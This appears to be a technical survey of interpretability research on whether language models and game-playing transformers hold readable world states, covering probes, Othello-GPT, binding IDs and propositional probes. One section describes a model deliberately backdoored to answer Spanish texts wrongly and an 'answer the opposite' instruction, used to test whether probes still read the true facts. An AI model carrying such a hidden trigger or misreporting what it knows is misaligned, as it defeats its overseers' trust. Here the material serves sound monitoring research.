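Probes can also test for intermediate states in tasks that require a chain of steps. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly to follow a permutation from one element to the next. For each step, it trains a probe after every layer, at the token just before the answer, and subtracts the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels. A step counts as becoming readable at the first layer where the difference reaches 0.5. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) trains probes for the current and next states on models that reason in vectors instead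 of written words. The same approach would suit a large pretrained model reading box stories without names, but no one seems to have published this.

Evidence from outputs suggests that pretrained models often fail to update a state internally when an event's effect depends on the previous state. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), a model moves files that may be locked. It is told when a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so it has to work that out from the earlier state. Mouseli and Moayedi asked about a file's state without allowing any reasoning and compared the probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked". These readings became less reliable after a change, and Qwen3-8B tended to favour the old state.

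The model's actions had the same weakness. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock, compared with 1.4 to 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. Earlier notes did not remove the need for fresh reasoning. When a note correctly described a file as unlocked but a later event locked it, the model still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases without fresh reasoning and in 21 with it. In all 21, an earlier event had changed the same lock, and the model's reasoning ended in the wrong conclusion that the file was unlocked. In a rerun, numbering the events reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

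## Can a single position ever hold a whole world state?

### How much room the boxes need

The limited size of a single vector is unlikely to explain why the global probes failed on box stories, because describing seven boxes takes few bits. Suppose eight of the 100 objects are in boxes, as at the end of the running example. There are about 1.86 × 10¹¹ ways to choose the eight, so recording the choice takes log₂(1.86 × 10¹¹) ≈ 37.4 bits. Recording which of the seven boxes each object is in takes another 8 × log₂ 7 ≈ 22.5 bits. The total is about 60 bits, or slightly less because no box holds more than three objects.

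In CodeLlama-13B the vector has 5,120 entries. At 16 bits per entry, it could store the state more than a thousand times over. A linear probe needs the state in a linearly readable form, but the vector has room for that too. Giving each pair of object and box its own direction takes 700 directions, which could all be at right angles to each other in 5,120 dimensions. Other information the model uses to predict text takes up some of this room, but lack of space is still an unlikely explanation.

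In Othello, small transformers hold nearly all of the board state at a single position, in a vector of 512 entries. The board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, so its state takes at most 64 × log₂ 3 ≈ 101 bits to encode.

### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model received one token per move, giving the square of the new disc, and no information about the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without the quarter of possible games that open at C5 still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

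An Othello move doesn't name the discs that change colour, much like the box stories that move contents without naming them. The last mention of a square shows that it holds a disc, but not the disc's current colour.

Li and colleagues trained probes on the vector at the latest move to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes never had an error rate below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the untrained network. The vector evidently encoded the board, apparently in a non-linear form.

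Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the labels had been the problem. The model predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. They therefore relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" from that player's point of view. With these labels, a linear probe did better than the non-linear one had with colours. The table shows the percentage of squares classified correctly at some layers, numbered from 0 as in the study.

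| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Non-linear, black or white | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine or yours | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. If mistakes were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would make all 64 squares correct on about 77% of boards (0.996⁶⁴). The probe on T5 recovered all seven beakers in only 14.3% of texts.

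### How the wrong labels hide a linear code

Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. Even if the vector has one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe cannot recover the colour, for the same reason that it cannot match an object's location with the number of the queried box. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspects that the earlier non-linear probe combined the two features itself.

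The linear probe's score of 75% fits this explanation. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would be right about 75% of the time.

Nanda found the better labels, which are relative to the player, by examining individual neurons. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron was active when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves it was active when the colours were swapped. A linear probe trained only on odd-numbered moves was nearly perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on even-numbered moves once its output was reversed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also favours these labels, and reports that a linear probe works even on an Othello model with one layer. A single layer can do little to replay a game, so part of the board is probably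 easy to infer from who played where.

In the box task, a model could, for example, represent an object's location relative to the box in the latest operation rather than by box number. The global probes of Tang and colleagues might miss this code, as they might miss one based on the order of mention. Researchers can try other labels, but if they try enough of them, one will do well by chance, so they need to test the best one on new texts.

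### Writing a new board into the vector

Li and colleagues also edited the board by adjusting the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated this at each layer from the middle of the model upwards, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues achieved 0.10 errors just by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream.

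In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, Baldwin ran a linear probe backwards to turn a desired board into a vector of 512 numbers, then replaced the model's whole vector with it after a single layer. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, where the model's predictions closely matched the new board, though not perfectly, probably because attention in later layers still brought in information from the real moves. Because the new vector was built only from a board, this is the most direct evidence that one position can hold a whole world state in a form that later layers can use.

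Smaller edits showed that the squares are not encoded entirely separately. Flipping the disc at A1 could also flip the one at B2, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlapped.

### Chess and Sudoku

The clean Othello results came from random games. For a model trained on only about 140,000 championship games, the error rate of the non-linear probes never fell below 9.4%. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this model had seen too few games, and trained transformers on 16 million human chess games. Linear probes, again with separate labels for each side's own pieces, classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model and about 75% in an untrained one. When Karvonen deleted a piece from the model's internal board, 92.0% of its moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared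 with 40.5% when the activations were left alone.

In Sudoku, a model may divide up the state differently from a person. The player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three block contains each digit once. An eight-layer transformer trained on worked solutions solved 97.5% of new puzzles. At the marker that ends the list of given digits, linear probes for the digit in each filled cell scored 0.983 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for whether a digit was present in a particular row, column or block scored 1.0, as did probes for whether a digit could still go in a particular empty cell.

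The facts about rows, columns and blocks are not quite the whole grid. Suppose rows 1 and 2 have a 5 and a 7 in column 1 and the same two digits in column 4:

| | Column 1 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 5 |

Swapping every 5 and 7 in this table leaves the same digits in both rows, both columns and both blocks, so every empty cell can still take the same digits as before. A model that only has to fill the remaining cells doesn't need to distinguish the two grids, which may be why the probes for individual cells fell short.

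### What the next token requires

The leading explanation for the contrast with box stories is that models build the state that is useful for their training task. After every move, Othello-GPT has to spread its probability over all the legal moves, and almost any disc can affect which moves are legal. In a box story, the next word after "Box 1 contains the" depends on only one box. Earlier in the story, it depends on even less. After "Move the apple in Box", only the apple's location matters. After "Remove the", it matters which objects are in boxes, but not where. So even a model trained only on box stories could predict every word without ever having the whole state at one position.

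Othello-GPT provides some support. Late in the game, a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a model can identify the legal moves without knowing the exact board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the model sometimes computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this became more common as the game went on. Their probes also became less accurate near the end. They could not tell whether the model doesn't fully compute the board because it has an easier method, or uses the easier method because it can't compute the board. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so the model was still using it.

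Comparing Othello-GPT with a language model does not isolate this cause, because the experiments differ in too many ways:

| | Othello-GPT | CodeLlama-13B on box stories |
|---|---|---|
| Training | only Othello games | general text and code |
| What the next token depends on | nearly the whole board | at most one box at the question |
| Changes named in the text | the new disc, but no flipped discs | every object and box affected |
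| Success at the task | 99.99% of top moves legal | full contents right in 1 to 23% of cases |
| Examples for the probes | accuracy levelled off after about 100,000 | probably about 700 stories |

The last row matters because, if the global probes needed anything like 100,000 examples, they could not have succeeded. Nanda also warns against generalising from Othello-GPT to language models, since Othello-GPT probably has far more parameters than its small world requires, whereas a language model always has too few.

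### Two predictions that failed

In 2026, one experimenter tested a strict version of the explanation, that the residual stream contains a feature if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. The tests used seven small worlds, including Othello, Bach chorales, routes through cities, mazes and web server logs. For each world, the experimenter trained one transformer on the real sequences, another on the same sequences with the tokens shuffled within each, and a third on tokens shuffled across the whole dataset. Shuffling within sequences preserves which tokens occur together but destroys their order. If a probe does equally well on the real and shuffled versions, it is probably detecting only which tokens appear.

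The city routes show why such controls are useful. Probes could identify which part of the city a route had reached, with accuracy more than 50 percentage points higher than on an untrained network. But the latest token names a place, so the model has little to track, and swapping activations between routes showed that most of this information was already in the token embeddings, before the first layer.

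The strict hypothesis did well at first. Othello models encoded the board, and the Bach models did not encode the beat within the bar, which was not needed to predict the next note. The experimenter then published two predictions before training the models concerned, and both failed:

- In the maze, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the starting cell should have been unreadable late in the path. The probe identified it 20% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained network. The prediction had allowed a gap of at most 10 points.
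- The experimenter then made an exception for features that attention might simply copy forward from the input, and predicted that unneeded features requiring computation would still be absent. In the server logs, however, the number of large responses so far in a session was readable, with a gap of 22 points after controlling for position in the session.

The distance to the goal in the maze also went against the hypothesis, because the model was supposed to encode it and did not.

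The second failure is less clear than the first. A session with many large responses may come from a different kind of visitor, which could help a model predict the next request. If so, it was a mistake to judge the count useless. Neither model had passed a test of producing valid next steps, and both were tiny, with at most 13 million parameters.

I think a weaker version of the explanation holds. A vector may still contain some information about a feature that is useless for predicting the next token, so we can't infer from the structure of the box task that the other six boxes are absent from the final vector. But a probe that finds the starting cell one time in five recovers far less than one that reads 99.6% of a chessboard. All the complete and accurate states found so far are in models whose next token depends on most of the state.

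### Does a readable board amount to a world model?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a model can pass the usual tests without having a coherent picture of its world. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes valid predictions in more than 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board.

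Their remedy is to test longer continuations. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. In the box world, "Remove the jar from Box 2" is possible only if the jar is there. Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests:

- In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both. Putting the watch into Box 1 and then moving the apple there leaves the same state as doing it in the opposite order.
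- In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different states. Recall is the share of the shortest distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are real.

The uniform Connect-4 model has a recall of zero, because it never distinguishes any two states.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were valid, and probes suggested that the activations encoded the current location. But the street map reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also failed when a detour was necessary. Models of Othello and logic puzzles likewise did well on some tasks despite being far from coherent.

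*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how models extrapolate from a small amount of new information. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted trajectories very well, but its force predictions followed a nonsensical law rather than Newton's. Othello models tended to extrapolate based on which moves were legal next, which suggests that they treat boards with the same legal moves as similar even when the discs differ. This can do harm because two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different ones a turn later, whereas the two grids in the Sudoku example allow the same placements until the end.

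Individual neurons also suggest that Othello-GPT relies partly on narrow rules. Nanda describes one neuron that seems to detect an empty square at C0, an opponent's disc at D1 and the player's own disc at E2. These squares lie on a diagonal, so C0 is a legal move. A large collection of such rules could produce legal moves without a general concept of trapping discs. But this rule takes the state of three squares as its input, so it is also evidence for an internal board.

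On the other side, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the Othello experiments to seven kinds of model, including T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. It matches the models' representations to board positions without labelled examples, and all seven reach up to 99% accuracy in some cases. This is good evidence against the suspicion that a trained probe created the board, or that the finding depends on one small GPT. Neither this result nor the editing experiments address coherence over longer continuations. The editing experiments check only the next move after each edit, which is the kind of test that the Connect-4 example calls into question.

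The two sets of findings are compatible because a model can hold almost the whole board at one position and still fail as a simulator of the game. A probe accuracy of 99.6% per square is excellent, but if mistakes were independent, about 23% of boards would still have at least one wrong square. The next move may not depend on that square, so a test of single moves will often miss the mistake. A longer continuation is more likely to depend on it, and the distinction test is designed to find continuations that do.

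## Can a state spread over many token positions be read out?

Othello-GPT gathers its board state at one position, but a language model could instead store each fact near the words that state it and retrieve it when a question makes it relevant. A probe on one position can miss such a state, even if it is applied at the right word. Suppose a sentence says that the watch is in Box 1, and the model adds matching tags to the vectors at "watch" and "1". The tag means "ninth" because the watch is the ninth object in the story. The first vector then identifies the watch and the second identifies Box 1, but neither contains the fact that the watch is in Box 1. A probe at "1" trained to detect the watch would fail because the tag stands for a different object in each story. A linear probe on both vectors would also fail because it can't check whether the tags match, but a probe that compares the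 tags could recover the location.

### Tags that pair names with countries

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found tags much like these. Their main texts consist of sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by one that places Bob in the capital of Thailand. If the question is which city Bob lives in, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France. They propose that it does so with binding IDs, tags that it adds to the vectors for the words:

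vector at the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

vector at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g encode the word itself, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the tag for pair k. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's. This also works under the causal mask. "Alice" comes before "France", so the vector at "Alice" cannot encode France, but it can encode that Alice belongs to the first pair.

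Feng and Steinhardt tested the proposal on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. When they replaced the vectors at "France" with those at the first country in another text, the model connected Alice with the new country and Bob still with Thailand. When they changed the position signals so that the two names in effect exchanged places, the answers hardly changed. The model therefore doesn't pair words simply by proximity.

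They then swapped only the tags. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 texts, which cancelled out the particular names and countries. They added this difference to the first word's vector and subtracted it from the second's. The table shows how often the model still gave the original text's correct answer.

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
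|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either set of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. Damage to the vectors alone would not easily explain this pattern. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also transfer between tasks. With three pairs, tags that Feng and Steinhardt estimated from texts about fruit gave 80% accuracy on the texts about capitals, and tags from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the capitals texts themselves and 33% for guessing. All sufficiently large models in the Pythia and LLaMA families used such tags, and the swaps worked more reliably in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which a model connects the facts without binding IDs. The model also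 confuses two tags if their vectors are close together, which could matter in a story with seven boxes and a dozen operations.

### Is the tag a place in the order?

In these texts, each pair's number is also its place in the order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the earlier work had not isolated this order signal, which they call an ordering ID. They found a subspace, a limited set of directions in the activations, that mainly encodes whether an entity or attribute comes first, second or third. Changing the activations within this subspace changes which attribute the model connects with which entity. In one of their examples, coffee is in Box Z, a stone is in Box M and a map is in Box H.

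Token position is a confound for probes of this signal, because the third name in a text usually has a later position than the second. In the blog post *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, jackransome trained linear probes to extract a character's index from the name, and added random padding before and within many of the prompts to break the link between index and position.

Order does not seem to be the only signal. Tang and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found at least three binding mechanisms that work together. Their roles vary with the context, and the positional one is strongest near the beginning and end of a text. A probe that relied on order alone might therefore do worst on the boxes in the middle of the opening description.

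### A probe that reads whole propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024; ICLR 2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding tags to build a probe that reads a whole text at once and outputs a set of statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical study, explains why this design matters by distinguishing probes for concepts, such as "cat", from probes for propositions, such as "the cat sat on the mat". The probe in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* tests whole propositions that the researcher supplies, whereas the probe by Feng and colleagues finds the concepts first and then joins them into propositions.

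Each text gives a country, a favourite food and an occupation for each of two people, making six propositions. Feng and colleagues studied Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, with 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 entries. They trained the probe only on simple templates, such as "Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan." For testing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the texts as short stories and then translate the stories into Spanish.

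#### Recognising the concepts

The first part of the probe has four linear classifiers, one each for names, countries, foods and occupations. Each classifier reads the layer 20 activation at every token. It has a direction u for each possible value. For Italy, u is the average activation for Italy minus the average over all countries. The classifier assigns each token the value whose u has the largest dot product with the token's activation, or no value if every dot product is below a threshold.

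The templates determine which countries a text mentions, but not which token's activation represents each one. Feng and colleagues therefore used gradients to estimate how much each position and layer contributed to what the model could report about the text. The middle layers at the last token of a word were the most informative.

#### Finding the binding subspace

The second part measures how strongly two activations belong together. Feng and colleagues wanted a measure that would also work on tags absent from their simple training texts, so they derived it from the model's behaviour:

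1. They take a text with two people and two countries, and move both people's tags to the midpoint between them. They do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and the probability of the right answer falls to about one half.
2. They add a small vector x to the first name's activation and subtract it from the second's. They add and subtract another vector, y, for the countries.
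3. They ask where each person lives and average the probabilities of the two correct answers. This average is F(x, y). It rises above one half if the model treats x and y as matching tags.

If F is approximately 0.5 + xᵀHy, the matrix H contains the model's matching rule, and the mixed second derivative of F with respect to x and y recovers it. A singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, then orders the directions by how much they affect the pairing. Keeping the top 50 gives the binding subspace, and the similarity of two activations Z₁ and Z₂, taken from layer 15, is

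d(Z₁, Z₂) = Z₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z₂

with U and S restricted to those 50 directions.

Feng and colleagues tested the subspace by swapping only this part of two names' activations. In texts with three people, the swap changed the country the model gave for each of those two people but not for the third, although the subspace had been computed from texts with two people. The similarity measure also paired the words correctly in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", so it does more than detect which words share a sentence. But with three people, the measure did not clearly separate the second from the third, and seven boxes would be a considerably harder test.

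#### Joining the words

For each country, food or occupation it recognises, the probe selects the name with the highest similarity and outputs the pair. The word's type determines the relation, so "Italy" produces LivesIn and "secretary" produces WorksAs.

A probe of this kind could ease the shortage of training examples in the box task. It would need 100 directions for objects, seven for boxes, and one shared measure of binding, rather than a separate direction for each of the 700 object-box pairs.

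### How accurate is the probe?

The table compares the probe with the model's own answers to questions about each person. It gives the share of texts with all six propositions correct and the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct propositions in the output divided by the number of distinct propositions in the output and the true set combined. If one of the six output propositions is wrong, the index is 5/7, or 0.71.

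| Texts | Probe: all six correct | Probe: Jaccard | Answers: all six correct | Answers: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, after the same instruction | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
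| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

The transfer to stories and to Spanish is impressive for a probe trained on templates, but it is much weaker for whole texts than for single propositions. Most of the loss seems to come from errors in recognising the words. The four concept classifiers found exactly the right set of names in 99% of the short stories, foods in 85%, countries in 92% and occupations in 88%. If their mistakes were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories, so the joining step could have caused errors in only about another 13%.

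The probe needs the binding subspace, though. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random subspace of the same size, the Jaccard index on the templates fell to 0.33 and the probe never got a whole text right. Attaching all six facts to the same person would score the same, since three would be correct and the index would be 3/9. A 50-dimensional subspace that they fitted by gradient descent scored only 0.35.

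### When the model's answers go wrong

The last four rows of the table cover situations Feng and colleagues designed to make the model answer incorrectly. The instruction "Always answer the opposite." ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probe. This is useful evidence that the probe reads facts from the text rather than the answer the model is about to give. But the instruction is a mild test of whether the internal record survives an attack, because nothing in it should cause the model to misread the text.

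The second situation is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Afterwards, none of its answers matched the truth, but the probe's Jaccard index fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. The probe still recovered most of the individual facts, although it got all six right in only 9% of texts.

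For the third, they wrote texts in which two people's genders go against stereotype. For example, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, the person in Singapore is male, and the person in Canada is female. When asked for the CEO's gender, the model may wrongly answer "male". The probe checks whether the activation at "CEO" is more similar to the one at "male" or the one at "female". Both methods were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the probe's accuracy fell much less. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both how the model connects the facts and how it uses them to answer.

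None of these tests included a change of state, such as a person moving house or changing jobs. Feng and colleagues say future probes would need to handle such changes.

### How the model gathers the facts

The model has its own way of joining what the tags connect. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced it for boxes whose contents never change. They found four groups of attention heads, the units that copy information from one position to another within a layer. Tang and colleagues describe the groups, which would work as follows on "The peach is in Box 1" and "Box 1 contains the":

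| Group | Active at | Attends to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | "1" in the description, early layers | the description | the peach's place in the order |
| C | "1" in the question, middle layers | the earlier "1" | the same place in the order |
| B | the final "the", middle layers | "1" in the question | the same place in the order |
| A | the final "the", later layers | "peach" | the word itself |

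The heads in groups D, C and B pass on only the object's place in the order. The word "peach" reaches the final position in the last step, when group A uses that place to find it.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe a general form of this process, which they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag. One copy, the address, sits beside a useful piece of information, the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention copies the payload to the later token. They suggest that models learn to do this because a model processes text without knowing what will follow, so labelling facts for later retrieval is more practical than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

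Prakash and colleagues tested the idea mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob fills his container with beer, then Carla fills hers with coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is the first drink, tea. They copied the vector at the last token from the second story into the first.

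Copying the vector after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. The vector must have carried something like "the first drink", and in the original story the first drink is beer. At those layers, the model has already selected its answer but has not yet retrieved the word. A linear probe trained to detect particular drinks there would probably miss this information, which may help explain why Tang and colleagues' local probes did best near the final layers.

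The model connects a character, a container and a drink earlier, at the drink's token. Swapping the tags there, in layers 33 to 38, made the model retrieve the other drink. Because of the causal mask, the vectors at those tokens cannot depend on the question, so the model had stored this connection before it processed the question.

Tests at single positions can miss a fact, as a further experiment shows. Some stories state whether one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues changed the model's answer by replacing the vectors of that sentence between layers 10 and 23, or those of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, they had to replace both sets. Their explanation is that changing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched, so attention cannot match them. A negative result from replacing a single vector, such as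 the one at a full stop, therefore needs the same caution as a negative result from a probe.

### What happens when an operation adds an object

The drinks never change after a character pours them, and the 2024 circuit covers only opening descriptions. Tang and colleagues extended the analysis to put operations. In their simplest case, Box 1 starts with a peach in the description and gains a watch in one put sentence, so the model has to retrieve both. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time in CodeLlama-13B and measured the effect on the probability of each object. They found one circuit for the peach and another for the watch.

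Both circuits have the four groups, and they share a fair number of heads in groups A and B but hardly any in groups C and D. Tang and colleagues then transplanted the heads' activity from one circuit to the other, one group at a time, and checked whether the two correct objects were still the model's two most likely words. Transplanting group D worked best. Its heads seem to do the same job in both circuits, connecting an object with a box number, even though the circuits for descriptions and put sentences use mostly different heads for it.

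They also compared the directions that carry the order signal. They shuffled the sentences, replaced the objects with new ones and copied the resulting vector at the final "the" into the model's run on the original text. In the middle layers, this made the model name the original objects in the corresponding places. They then searched for a small set of directions that would produce the same effect for the description's object, and another for the put object. Each set worked about equally well for both objects, and the two sets overlapped strongly around layers 15 to 25. Gemma-2-2B gave similar results.

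The model appears to handle a put sentence as another fact to label and retrieve. It can find the peach and the watch in parallel, without first revising a record of Box 1. This works because a put operation leaves every earlier fact true, whereas moving the apple makes the opening statement that it is in Box 0 false.

### Is the joined state the model's or the probe's?

The propositional probe outputs a complete list of facts that no single vector contains. Arguably, this list exists only in the probe. The model compares tags for the person in the question, whereas the probe compares them for everybody. The probe also applies its own rules, such as assigning every country to somebody, however low the similarity. Assembling a state from scattered parts proves little by itself, because a program could extract the same six propositions from the words on the page, and the page has no model of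 the world.

There are good reasons, however, to credit the model rather than the probe. The joining step fails with a random subspace, so it depends on tags that the model created. Feng and colleagues derived the matching rule from how the model answers questions, and swapping the tags changes those answers. A transformer can also make this comparison itself, because attention scores pairs of positions with a product of much the same form. The probe also reproduces the model's gender stereotypes, and there is no obvious reason it would if it worked out the facts independently. Similarly, when a relational database keeps people and addresses in separate tables with matching ID numbers, a query that joins the tables retrieves addresses that were already stored.

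For facts that never change, the more convincing view is that the state belongs to the model, even though the model stores it as separate labelled parts and not as one assembled representation. The probe applies the same simple rule to every text, and the model applies a similar rule when it answers a question.

Boxes whose contents change are harder for a probe of this design. In the running example, it would find "apple" in both the opening description and the move sentence, and would probably output both In(apple, Box 0) and In(apple, Box 1). It would also output In(jar, Box 2), although the jar has been removed. To output only the current state, the probe would need rules that later sentences override earlier ones and that "remove" cancels a fact. If the researcher supplied those rules, the probe would be tracking the state itself.

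The model could instead mark the outdated facts itself. The causal mask prevents it from changing the vector at the first "apple" after reading a later operation, so it would have to put the mark at a later token. Tang and colleagues looked for one such mark, a removal tag, using probes for object-box pairs. A fair test would fit the joining rule on stories without operations, leave it unchanged, and add only a detector for such marks. If the probe then left out the apple in Box 0 and the jar in Box 2, without any rule about sentence order, the model would have done the updating.

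## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A location probe can succeed by reading information that the model does not use in its answers. For example, the vector at "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2" differs from the vector at "jar" in the opening description, if only because different words come before it, and a probe may detect the removal from that difference. A correlation between activations and labels does not show whether later layers use the difference. To test this, researchers change the information and let the model continue. Such experiments showed that T5 and BART use the vectors at the words for a beaker, and that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board. In the box task, the most revealing case is the remove operation, where the model does not use the signal at the position where probes read it best.

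### Erasing what a probe reads

Suppose a probe has a single row of weights w, so that it scores a vector h by w · h. The null space of w is the set of vectors whose score is zero. A researcher can move h into the null space by subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

For a probe with several independent rows in a matrix W, the formula is h′ = h − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wh. In both cases, the probe's output then depends only on its offsets, so it gives the same answer for every text. The researcher replaces h with h′ and runs the remaining layers as usual.

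Here is a two-dimensional example with w = (3, 4), where a positive score means that the jar has been removed:

| | Vector before | Score | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar removed | (2, 1) | 10 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Jar present | (1, −2) | −5 | (1.6, −1.2) |

Both vectors now score zero, but they still differ. If other texts follow the same pattern, a new probe trained on the projected vectors could tell the cases apart again. Iterative null-space projection therefore trains a new probe after each projection and erases what that probe reads, until no probe does well.

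### Where the model marks a removal

Tang and colleagues point out that removal is harder to study than addition, because a correct answer reflects a removal only by omitting the removed object. They began by comparing texts with and without a remove sentence. In 500 pairs the sentence removed an object from the queried box, and in another 500 it removed one from a different box.

In CodeLlama-13B, adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text. The removed object gained much less than the others, so it fell in the ranking of likely next words. It also fell, though not as far, when the sentence was about a box other than the one being queried. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which had no special training on code, showed the same effect.

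To find the source of this suppression, Tang and colleagues used their three-way probes (there, removed or never there), one for each of the 700 object-box pairs. They read the vector at either the object's name or the box number in every descriptive sentence and operation, and scored the probes on the pair that the sentence describes.

The probes did better overall at the box number than at the object's name because of move sentences. At "apple" in "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", neither box number has appeared yet, so the probe can't tell which box the apple is leaving unless the vector already encodes its location. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes at the object's name reached about 84%, which is what they would score by guessing between "there" and "removed" on moves and being right about everything else. If the model looked up the apple's location on reaching its name, the probes should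 be able to score higher. When Tang and colleagues left out the moves for CodeLlama, the probes at the object's name were almost perfect and those at the box number became clearly worse. The signal at the box number also weakened as the story grew longer, while the one at the object's name stayed fairly stable.

They then erased the signal. For each operation, they took 100 texts with a single operation that the model had answered correctly, projected the vector at one token in one layer into the null space of the probe's weights, and let the model write its answer. For a removal, the erasure had to bring the removed object back while leaving the box's other objects in the answer. For an addition, it had to make the new object disappear without affecting the old ones. These were the results in the early layers of CodeLlama:

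| Operation | Erasure at the object's name | Erasure at the box number |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | the removed object comes back and the others stay | the removed object stays out |
| Put | the new object disappears, but often the old ones do too | the new object disappears and the old ones stay |

A move behaved like a removal from one box and an addition to another. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

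Tang and colleagues tried several other changes to the box number's vector in CodeLlama, but none brought a removed object back. They erased the signal in many layers at once, pushed the vector to the other side of the probe's boundary, and strengthened the signal that the object was present.

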